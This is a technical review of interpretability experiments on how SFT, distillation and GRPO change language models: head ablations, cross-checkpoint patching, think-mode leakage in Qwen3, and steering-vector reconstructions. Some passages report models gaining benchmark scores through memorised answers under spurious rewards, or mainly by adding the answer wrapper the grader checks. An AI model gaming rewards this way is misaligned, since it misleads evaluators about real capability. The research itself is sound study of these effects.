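Removing the SFT heads almost completely destroyed the baseline's performance, even though these heads were by definition missing from the baseline's circuit. The circuit search must have missed something the model needed, perhaps because the heads contribute equally to the clean and corrupted texts and so get low scores on both. Park and colleagues report the same collapse at every SFT checkpoint. If they had tested only the trained checkpoints, the collapse would have looked like strong evidence that SFT had built essential new heads.

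Scaling is in principle a good test of reweighting. If GRPO improves a model by making certain heads stronger, strengthening those heads in the baseline should reproduce some of the improvement, and weakening them should lower its scores. After 100 to 200 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, the model's scores rose to about 20% on AIME, 43% on AMC and 67% on MATH. Strengthening the heads raised MATH by 4.2 points but lowered AMC by 8.4. Weakening them raised MATH by 7.0 points and AMC by 3.6, which is closer to the effect of GRPO.

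On AIME, the model went from solving four problems to solving one, whether the heads were weakened by half or strengthened. Park and colleagues attribute the drop after weakening to the loss of heads that help with AIME-style problems, but strengthening those heads should not have caused an equal drop. Disturbing the model's normal activity, or chance on so few problems, would explain both results. The MATH gains are also uncertain, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.5 points across three seeds for this base model on their MATH set.

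When Park and colleagues scaled up the single head from step 2,500 of the other GRPO run, the scores barely changed. The model at that step could solve some problems that the baseline had failed, such as one about a walker whose travel time includes a coffee shop stop. It also failed a problem about complex numbers that the baseline had solved, because it got a sign wrong and answered 1134 instead of 540. These examples illustrate what GRPO gained and lost in this run, but they don't link either the gains or the losses to a head.

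The study does not test what happens when the GRPO heads are removed from a GRPO-trained model, which is the experiment most relevant to reinforcement learning. It therefore does not show that any improvement from GRPO depends on those heads.

### Which outcomes the data fit

Park and colleagues did not examine the attention patterns or outputs of individual emergent heads. They inferred from importance scores and ablations that the heads are functionally specialised, but a recruited head could produce the same results. The data therefore cannot show that SFT, distillation or GRPO gave any head a new function. The data rule this out only for the extra heads in Qwen3's non-thinking mode.

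The baseline's collapse shows that at least some of the SFT heads were already in use before SFT. This fits reweighting better than recruitment of unused heads, though a head could have served a general purpose before SFT and taken on a different function during it.

The GRPO results are compatible with recruitment, reweighting, and heads drifting across the cut-off. Removing the same heads from the baseline and from a GRPO checkpoint, on the same text and with random groups of heads for comparison, would help distinguish these explanations. The change could also be spread throughout the network, since the circuits keep only the strongest edges and many slight shifts could show up as a few heads appearing and disappearing.

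Park and colleagues are probably right that GRPO makes better use of existing pathways, but their circuits are not the main evidence for this. They draw partly on other researchers' findings that reinforcement learning makes sparse changes to a model's weights and that the base model often limits what the trained model can do.

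## Swapping heads and activations between the two models

Ablation can show that a head matters before and after training, but not whether the trained head does something the old one could not. A more direct test is to copy a head's output, weights or attention pattern from one checkpoint into the other while both process the same tokens, then measure how far the receiving model's behaviour moves towards the other's.

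### What success and failure mean

Copying heads or activations from the trained model into the starting checkpoint tests whether they are enough to produce some of the new behaviour, while replacing them in the trained model with the starting checkpoint's versions tests whether the trained model's gain depends on them.

| What the experimenter copies | Trained into starting: new behaviour appears | Starting into trained: new behaviour fades | Little changes |
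|---|---|---|---|
| A head's output | The old model's later layers can already use what the trained head writes | The gain depends on what this head now writes, wherever the change began | Other heads do the same job, or the head works only with changed later layers |
| A head's weights | Training stored part of the change in this head | The gain needs the head's new weights | The change lies elsewhere, or these weights work only together with others |
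| An attention pattern | Reading different tokens is enough | The gain depends on which tokens the head reads | The change concerns what the head writes, or lies elsewhere |

Output swaps are easy to misread because copying the output of a late head that writes the answer may simply copy the better model's answer. That output depends on everything the better model computed before it. Copying weights avoids this problem because the receiving model has to compute the output itself, but copying one component may do nothing if a change needs several to work together. Copying an attention pattern fixes which tokens a head reads and leaves the receiving model to supply their content. However, the pattern still depends on the head's inputs as well as its weights, as an output does.

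Researchers often report the result as a fraction of the gap between the two checkpoints:

transferred fraction = (patched score − receiving model's score) / (source model's score − receiving model's score)

The fraction of the score gap closed by copying is 0 if the receiving model's score did not change and 1 if it reached the other model's score. This fraction is unreliable when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.06, an error of 0.01 in the patched score changes the fraction by about 0.17.

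### Entity tracking and the first cross-model patches

Cross-model patching comes from a study of supervised fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B prompts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and end with "Box F contains the". The model named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, reached 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

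Path patching identified 72 heads in Llama-7B that together could do the task as well as the full model. Some find the position of the right object and pass it on. Others, called value fetchers, use that position to attend to the object and copy it to the output. Prakash and colleagues then kept only these 72 heads in each tuned model and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. Goat scored 73% and FLoat 72%, while random sets of the same size scored about 1%. The 72 heads therefore did better in the tuned models than in the original, but did not account for the whole gain. In Goat, they alone preserved 7 of the 16 extra points, and the remaining 9 required other heads.

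A fresh search in each tuned model found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. About a hundred of them would count as emergent under Park and colleagues' definition. But when the researchers copied outputs between prompts that differed in the object, the box label or the object's position, they found that the enlarged groups did the same jobs as the original ones. This is evidence that tuning did not add a new function to the model, though some of the added heads may have learned a function they didn't have before.

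In the cross-model test, the researchers ran Llama-7B and a tuned model on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of one group of Llama's heads with the tuned model's. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to the tuned models' level, so Llama could use what the tuned heads wrote. But value fetchers write the answer almost directly, so their outputs would also carry improvements from earlier layers.

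Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also raised accuracy substantially. This is better evidence of reuse, because Llama's own value fetchers still had to find and copy the object. They did so more accurately with better information about its position, so at least part of the gain did not require changing their weights.

### Copying the weights of heads that follow hints

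Gupta and colleagues followed a circuit through several stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning. They studied how models give up a correct multiple-choice answer after a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B", rather than how models reason. In most experiments, they read the answer from the logits of the option letters, before the model had written anything.

The study found two kinds of head. Reader heads attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option, while writer heads attend mostly to other tokens but have a large effect on the answer. In three instruction-tuned models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from prompts without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had changed. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

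To test whether post-training had built hint-following into these heads, researchers copied the base model's W_Q and W_O for three readers and three writers into the SFT checkpoint of Tulu-3-8B. Tulu-3 is a post-training pipeline that starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL. The SFT model chose the hinted answer on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and 81% to 82% after. In an instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. If the difference between the base and tuned models lay in these weights, both rates should have fallen sharply.

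Copying could also have no effect because the procedure does not work, so the researchers ran a positive control. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers from the SFT model into the base raised the rate of choosing the hinted answer from 21% to 57%. Copying all the weights of the first 12 layers raised it to 90%. This suggests that much of what SFT changed lies in early layers, and that the readers and writers respond to the output of those layers.

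This matches the division Sun and colleagues found in instruction following. They also traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to the MLP units that supplied them. On average, about 35% of these units matched those weight copying had identified, which supports the idea that the heads pass on a change stored earlier.

#### How the chat format activates existing heads

The prompt format makes the results of copying into the base model hard to interpret, because the Llama base model answered only 3% of the test questions correctly in chat format without a hint.

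Gupta and colleagues found that very little training was enough to change this. They fine-tuned the Llama base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints. In chat format, the resulting models chose the hinted answer on 86% to 94% of the prompts, compared with 80% for the full SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. In these briefly tuned models, resetting eight heads that they had found in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

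Even without training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate from 22% to 69%. In a separate test on 383 prompts, the turns more than doubled the effect of the hint, but the same text without the user and assistant roles did not raise it. SFT therefore seems to have activated heads that the base model already had.

### Swapping attention between the DPO and RL checkpoints

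The weight-copying experiments compare a base model with tuned models, so they do not test RL. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the RL checkpoints trained from them, measuring how much a hint raised the probability of the hinted answer. This effect grew during RL in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the increases ranged from about 0.04 to 0.12. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model showed no increase, but RL had changed its weights about 45 times less than the smaller Tulu model's.

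They then ran the DPO and RL checkpoints on the same prompts and gave each one the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader head. Each checkpoint used its own weights for everything else. On prompts with hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct.

| Layers with swapped attention patterns | Transferred fraction, Tulu-3-8B | Transferred fraction, OLMo-2-7B |
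|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Three reader layers | −0.29 and −0.27 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
| Layer 17, with the main writer head | 0.68 and 0.64 | – |
| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88 and 0.89 | – |
| 20 new random sets of six layers | All between −0.3 and 0.3 | All between −0.3 and 0.3 |

The two numbers in a cell are for the two directions of the swap. OLMo's main writer head is in a reader layer, so OLMo has no separate writer layer to test.

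#### The control that failed

The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers must transfer more than twice as much as the strongest control. The middle layers did not meet this criterion in Tulu, because random sets of layers that included layer 17 transferred about as much as they did (0.63 to 0.74).

The 20 new random sets for each pipeline excluded layer 17 as well as the middle and reader layers. All 80 results, two directions for each set, were small. But the new controls passed partly because they excluded layer 17, which had caused the earlier failure, and the researchers had discovered its role using the same questions. The evidence therefore supports a claim about a region that includes the middle layers and layer 17 in Tulu, rather than the middle layers alone.

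The swap also worked on two types of hint that were not used to find the heads. In the three cases where RL had measurably changed the hint's effect, the swap transferred 0.48 to 0.78 of the change. One random control in Tulu reached 0.47, so the swap differed less clearly from the controls there.

#### What RL seems to have changed

Copying only the queries in the middle layers transferred 0.54 to 0.57 of the change in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu. In Tulu, adding one fixed vector to the queries in each of these layers, regardless of the prompt, worked just as well. That looks more like a general increase in the layers' response to hints than a new rule for selecting tokens. In OLMo, though, the fixed vector worked less than half as well as copying the queries.

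The same layers already influenced the hint's effect before post-training. When the researchers increased the middle layers' attention to a hint in the Llama base from zero to four times the normal level, the hint's effect rose at every step, from 0.05 to 0.23. In the OLMo base, it rose at every step except the last. RL therefore seems to have reweighted an existing mechanism.

This does not identify a few heads that RL changed. Six layers of the Tulu model contain 192 heads, and scaling the attention of the three main readers alone transferred none of the change in Tulu and about 36% of it in OLMo. The patterns could also have changed because of new inputs, new query and key matrices, or both. The study shows that RL with checkable rewards can strengthen an existing circuit, but it is only limited evidence about reasoning, because following a hint is much simpler than solving a problem over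 thousands of tokens.

### Grafting layers from reasoning models

Researchers have also tried to improve mathematical reasoning by copying the weights of whole layers, rather than heads, between models. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning-trained version. They found a run of neighbouring layers whose representations differed most between the base and reasoning models, relative to the rest of the network. They then copied every weight in those layers into the instruction-tuned model, without further training.

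The grafts raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems used to choose the layers, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025, but two models got worse on AIME 2024. Grafts of the same width that did not overlap the chosen layers lowered average accuracy, so the improvement depended on which layers were grafted. With the chosen grafts, the receiving models still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before, compared with 82.2% for grafts elsewhere.

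These results show that some of the weight changes from reasoning training can work in a model that did not go through that training. They do not show that the layers contain reasoning heads, because each graft covered 15% to 35% of the network's layers and included all of their MLPs. Lee and colleagues also tracked the chosen layers during Olmo 3's training, but only through SFT. Separating RL's contribution would require grafts between an SFT or DPO checkpoint and the RL checkpoint trained from it.

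### Thinking leakage in Qwen3

Zhu and colleagues did the most complete set of swaps on an RL-trained reasoning model. Their GRPO runs in no-think mode seemed to reactivate Qwen3's think mode. They call this "thinking leakage" and looked for it in the activations and attention heads of three model sizes.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
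| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate after training | 84% | 86% | 94% |
| Activation shift α after training | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Reflection words are expressions such as "wait" and "let me check". For the think win rate, each response gets a score for how much more likely the original model is to produce it under the think prompt than under the no-think prompt. The win rate is the chance that a trained model's response scores higher than one of the original model's no-think responses, so it starts at 50%. All these measures moved towards their think-mode levels but did not reach them. In think mode, the original models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per response and used about 120 to 130 reflection words.

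The activation shift compares the effect of training with the effect of changing the prompt. For a fixed set of responses, the researchers averaged the residual stream at a middle layer and calculated

v = original model in think mode − original model in no-think mode

δ = trained model in no-think mode − original model in no-think mode

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

An α of 1 means that training moved the activations as far along the think direction as switching the prompt would, but α does not measure movement in other directions. If v were (2, 0) and δ were (1, 1), α would be 0.5 even though the activations had moved just as far at right angles to v. The 8-billion-parameter model was close to this example. Its activations shifted by 0.56 times the length of v along v, and by 0.58 times that length at right angles to it. Training therefore did more than move the model towards think mode, and α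 alone cannot show which part of the shift improved its accuracy.

#### Exchanging an eight-dimensional subspace

To test this, Zhu and colleagues exchanged only the part of the residual stream that distinguishes the two modes. They ran the original 8-billion-parameter model over the same responses with the think and no-think prompts and compared the activations. At each layer, they kept the average difference and the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation in the differences. These eight directions span a small subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream.

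During generation, one model wrote the answer while the other read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers updated the writing model's stream h as follows:

h_target ← h_target + Q Qᵀ (h_source − h_target)

The eight columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Multiplying by Q Qᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, so the update replaces that part of the activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

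| Exchanged part | Trained model with original values: accuracy (gain removed) | Original model with trained values: accuracy (gain transferred) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 18.9% |
| Think subspace | 24.4% (75%) | 30.0% (50%) |
| Eight directions of greatest variation in no-think mode | 36.1% (22%) | 24.4% (25%) |
| Eight random directions | 41.7% (−3%) | 21.1% (10%) |

Putting the original model's values into the trained model removed 75% of its gain and cut its average response from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. The reverse swap gave the original model half of the gain and lengthened its responses from 2,700 to 4,500 tokens. Since the subspace came from the original model alone, these results suggest that RL used a distinction the model already represented.

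The percentages are imprecise because each condition had only two answers to each of 90 problems. In the comparison the researchers specified in advance, exchanging the think subspace lowered the trained model's accuracy by 11.7 points more than exchanging the directions of greatest variation. If all the answers were independent, that difference would be about 2.4 standard errors. In the reverse direction, the think subspace did 5.6 points better than the same control, or about 1.2 standard errors on the same assumption. The evidence that the trained model depends on the subspace is therefore stronger than the evidence that the subspace transfers the gain better than other active directions.

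#### Heads that read the empty think block

In no-think mode, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block of four tokens. Later positions can get information from these tokens only through attention, so the researchers looked for heads that attend to them. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, while five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10%.

They then blocked attention from the response to these four tokens in the original models and measured α. The models processed fixed responses instead of generating their own.

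| Heads unable to read the empty block | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| A random 5% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| A random 1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Blocking 5% of the heads therefore moved the activations most of the way to think mode without any training. The comparison with random heads shows that blocking just any 5% would not do this, although most random heads barely attend to the block anyway. The selected heads are active when thinking is off, so they may also help explain why Park and colleagues found extra heads in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking circuits.

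To test whether RL acted through the same heads, Zhu and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with that head's output from the trained model, then measured the change in α at a later layer. In Qwen3-8B, a single head, L18H19, produced 44% of the full activation shift. This head gave 25% of its attention to the empty block in the original model. L18H19 also produced 37% of the shift in Qwen3-4B, and L19H13 produced 54% in Qwen3-1.7B. The effects were almost the same on 60 responses that had not been used to rank the heads.

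The researchers measured the 44% figure using activations on fixed text. They did not test how patching L18H19 alone changes the number of problems solved, so the figure does not mean that this head caused 44% of the accuracy gain. The effects of different heads also do not add up to 100%. In Qwen3-8B they add up to about 250%, because many heads affect the same later components.

L18H19 also does not look like a new reasoning head. It was already reading the signal for the model not to think, and the data are consistent with a change in how strongly that signal affects the rest of the network. RL may have changed how much the head attends to the block or what it writes after reading it. Swapping the head's output cannot distinguish these possibilities or show whether the change came from the head's weights or its inputs.

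#### Changed weights or changed inputs

The researchers also separated the change in each layer's output into two parts. If W is an original output matrix, ΔW the change that RL made to it, and x and x′ its input before and after training, then

change in output = W(x′ − x) + ΔW x′

More than 99% of the shift along the think direction came from the first term, in which the original matrix acts on a changed input. For an attention layer, W is W_O, and its input x′ already includes any changes to the head's queries, keys and values, so this result does not prove that RL only reused existing parts. A small weight change that passes through many layers will usually give a similar result, and Zhu and colleagues say that the result does not distinguish reuse from new computation.

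A more informative test applies only part of the RL update to the original model. The original model scored 18.9% and the fully trained one 43.1%. With only the changes to W_Q, W_K, W_V and the MLPs' input matrices, the model scored 34.3%, achieving 64% of the full gain. With only the changes to W_O and the MLPs' output matrices, it scored 25.0%, or 25% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore did not require changing the matrices that write directly into the residual stream. But each partial update covered every layer, so the test does not show whether a small set of heads produced the gain.

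#### Why GRPO would reactivate think mode

GRPO rewarded the model for correct answers, not for thinking at length. To see why it might still favour think mode, the researchers had the original 8-billion-parameter model answer each of 256 training questions 20 times, then divided each question's answers into groups of five. Correct answers were slightly more think-like than wrong answers to the same question. Among correct answers, those that were the only success in their group were the most think-like. They also had the largest advantages, because GRPO gives rare successes extra weight.

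They then calculated a single gradient step from these answers and measured the change in α.

| How the step weighted the answers | Change in α |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| Equal weight for every answer | +0.0006 |

The step moved the model towards think mode when the advantages matched the answers, but not when the researchers shuffled the advantages. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones both contributed. The shift plausibly began because think-like answers succeed a little more often, so GRPO makes them more likely. The result does not show that the same pressure continued throughout training.

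#### What the starting checkpoint already had

The study shows that much of GRPO's gain in Qwen3-8B comes from reactivating a way of reasoning that the starting checkpoint already had. The study cannot show how the checkpoint acquired it, since any new head functions could have formed during the model's earlier distillation. GRPO may also affect a pretrained model without a separate think mode differently, because that model has no empty think block to ignore and no trained mode to return to.

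### Patching after training with spurious rewards

Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when RL rewards random or wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that such training leads Qwen2.5-Math-7B to retrieve benchmark answers it memorised during pretraining. Copying activations from the RL-trained model into the base model recovered accuracy, and MLP outputs recovered more than attention head outputs did. Recovery was high up to layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21.

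The same procedure recovered almost nothing in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. These are weak controls, however, because spurious rewards had barely improved either model, so there was little gain to recover. Qwen3-8B is a more useful comparison because it did improve and showed signs of having memorised benchmark problems. Its patching results still resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Therefore, when patching fails to transfer a gain, that is not good evidence that the model learned something new.

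Yan and colleagues also restored the base model's MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on a set of MATH problems that they suspected the model had memorised. The base model scored 78% on the same set, so the three layers accounted for about 12 of the 20 points gained. The researchers had selected these problems because the base model got them wrong, so its 78% score suggests that the selection partly reflected chance or a different test setup.

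They again found that copying MLP outputs recovered more accuracy than copying head outputs in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model Park and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Some of a Qwen2.5 model's gain on an older benchmark may therefore come from recalled answers, and a search limited to attention heads would miss much of the mechanism.

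## Rebuilding the trained model's gains inside the base model

Swapping parts between checkpoints puts trained components into the starting model. A stricter test keeps all of the starting model's weights fixed and only adds steering vectors, which are vectors that induce some behaviour, to its residual stream. Every attention head therefore still computes the same function of its input. If a few steering vectors reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning (RL), the gain does not require new head functions, although the vectors may recruit or reweight heads by changing their inputs. RL could still have produced the gain in some other way.

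The simplest version adds one fixed vector to the output of each chosen layer, at every token of every prompt. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO or a related algorithm, then trained such vectors on the frozen starting models to imitate the RL-trained versions. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from RL. The smallest model in the study has 28 layers and a 1,536-dimensional residual stream, so a vector at every layer would add only about 43,000 trainable parameters to its 1.5 billion weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors alone matched full RL training on standard mathematics benchmarks, though with a narrow range of training settings.

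A vector that improves accuracy is not necessarily the one RL used. Cai and colleagues trained one set of vectors, then a second set at right angles to the first, and so on. On a science benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. All their starting models had already had reasoning training, so the vectors may have partly reactivated behavior learned in that training, much as GRPO reactivated think mode in Qwen3.

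### Nine pairs of base and reasoning models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, ran a similar test on pretrained models. They argue that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already carry out. Using a method called constructive model diffing, they try to rebuild the difference between the two models from interpretable parts.

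The study covered nine pairs of base and reasoning-trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the trained models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Four are DeepSeek's distillations of R1, trained with SFT alone. The last, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT on written reasoning and then with RL.

Venhoff and colleagues first sorted each trained model's reasoning into categories. They collected its answers to exam questions from many subjects, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Most have thousands of features, but these had only 5 to 15, so that each feature would capture a broad kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.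 A language model named the categories from example sentences. When they retrained one autoencoder with five different seeds, an average of 93% of its features matched between runs.

To find a steering vector for each category, they then ran the base model on the trained model's text and marked the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder used the trained model's activations to assign each position to a category. They optimised each category's vector, along with a small network that sets its strength, so that the steered base model would predict the trained model's next token. They added the vectors about 37% of the way through the layers.

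The finished hybrid runs both models side by side. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. If their predictions differ, the autoencoder uses the trained model's activations to select a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model, which then produces the token.

| Trained model | Training | Accuracy on MATH: base → hybrid → trained | Gap recovered, average of three benchmarks | Tokens steered on MATH |
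|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3 → 36.2 → 36.6 | 95% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1 → 55.2 → 58.6 | 81% | 4.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9 → 75.7 → 87.6 | 62% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 | 68% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | 66.5 → 68.1 → 93.4 | −2% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill 8B | SFT | 32.3 → 33.1 → 94.0 | −3% | 12.5% |
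| R1-Distill 14B | SFT | 63.4 → 69.5 → 97.0 | 19% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | SFT | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 | 20% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 | 20% | 22.7% |

The three benchmarks are GSM8K, a 500-problem MATH set and 1,000 other MATH problems. For the RL-trained models, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average while steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for SFT, but that matches their data only if QwQ-32B is included in the average. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%. The 32-billion-parameter pairs are the fairest comparison because they share a base model and have gaps of similar size. In those pairs, the hybrid recovered 68% of the gap for the RL-trained model and 20% for the distilled one.

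For the two larger RL-trained models, the hybrids also fell below the 76% average on harder problems, recovering only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two MATH sets. The highest percentages come from the smallest model, where RL had added only nine or ten points on those sets.

### What the hybrid takes from the trained model

The hybrid depends heavily on the trained model, which processes every token and determines where to steer and which vector to use. In a 500-token answer, steering 5% to 12% of tokens means 25 to 60 interventions, each at a point where the trained model would have written something else. If the base model is about to make an arithmetic error, the trained model's disagreement hints that the next token is wrong.

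Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two of the RL pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. On these pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and the 500-problem MATH set.

| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B pairs |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% in both |
| Random category at each intervention | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |
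| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

The hybrid therefore needs the right vector as well as the right place to intervene, but the choice of vector also comes from the trained model. Another useful control would be to have the base model write its second choice at every disagreement, without steering.

The vectors also contain information from the trained model, since the researchers optimised them on its text. A dozen vectors cannot store the answers to hundreds of problems, though they may capture how the trained model organises its work. The base model still has to produce correct steps with its own weights, which is good evidence that it could already carry out many of them.

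The experiment provides much less evidence about what controls when the trained model takes each step. That timing could depend on new heads, recruited heads or small changes throughout the network, and the hybrid would work equally well in each case. Cai and colleagues' fixed vectors need no timing signal from a trained model, which suggests that frozen weights can also supply the timing. But their starting models had already learned to reason at length.

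Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike RL, teaches the model new reasoning mechanisms, but they acknowledge that their vectors may be too limited to reproduce what SFT changed. This is a serious possibility, because when Cai and colleagues used teachers that had not been through RL, fixed vectors did much worse, and full training did best when the teacher's outputs were far from the starting model's. The low recovery after distillation may therefore partly reflect how much the model's writing changed.

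### Formatting and reasoning in a GRPO run

Steering can also reproduce a gain that has little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run, from step 0 to step 600. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints together. With a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 100 in one would have no relation to feature 100 in the next. With a shared one, each feature is the same direction throughout training, and its drift is

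Δ_f = average activation of feature f at the last checkpoint − its average activation at the start

At layer 27, close to the model's output, only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest drift there was more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the markers around mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that grew weaker respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. But the autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it may have missed other changes.

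The reward required a correct answer inside a set wrapper, such as an answer tag. Du and colleagues therefore measured strict accuracy, which requires both the correct answer and the wrapper; lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper; and the tag rate, the share of responses with a valid wrapper. They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model at layer 27.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
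|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steering at strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steering at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steering at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At strength 10, steering matched GRPO on strict accuracy, and random directions did not produce the same peak. Du and colleagues report that steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, though it did slightly better than GRPO in this test. Lenient accuracy changed little. The confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems, so GRPO added only four correct answers by this measure and steering seven.

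Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers where the grader could find them. On one problem, the starting model correctly worked out the answer 7 but left out the wrapper. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the wrapper. A researcher looking for heads that raise strict accuracy in a run like this could easily mistake formatting heads for reasoning heads.

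#### A later gain that steering does not explain

The first run had levelled off because its learning rate had decayed. Du and colleagues continued it for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy was then 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model, and the tag rate reached 98.3%. This looks like a real improvement in reasoning, though it amounts to only 13 more correct answers if the test again had 120 problems. The steering test does not cover this improvement because it used features from the shorter run.

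To find features that support the reasoning itself, the researchers selected a small set that seemed tied to arithmetic. These features were active in the base model's rare correct answers, for example, and responded more to hard mathematics than to trivial prompts. Removing them from the RL-trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. In other tests in the study, the GSM8K drop was 30 to 37 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setup.

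Holding the arithmetic features at a chosen level in the base model raised accuracy by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. The features stayed active as the RL-trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Something in the trained model sustains them, possibly an existing head that now contributes more or a head with a new function. Du and colleagues did not trace the effect to particular heads.

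The depth of the intervention may also have contributed to the failure. Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output, where letting their strength vary from token to token improved performance. A similar vector in an earlier layer might have recovered more of the gain.

The base model could sometimes produce correct answers to the problems that RL fixed. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that the RL-trained model got right. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. These are school-level problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether RL can extend what a model can solve on harder tasks.

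For natural tasks like these, it is hard to know which features a model lacked before training. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark with known target features to test whether RL can create new features, but they report no results from it.

### A backtracking direction that the base model does not use

A direction can exist in a base model but not have the effect it has after training. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's R1 distillation of it.

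The researchers ran the base and distilled models on the same reasoning text, generated by the distilled model, and recorded the activations at layer 10 about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. For each model, they subtracted the average activation to get a backtracking direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

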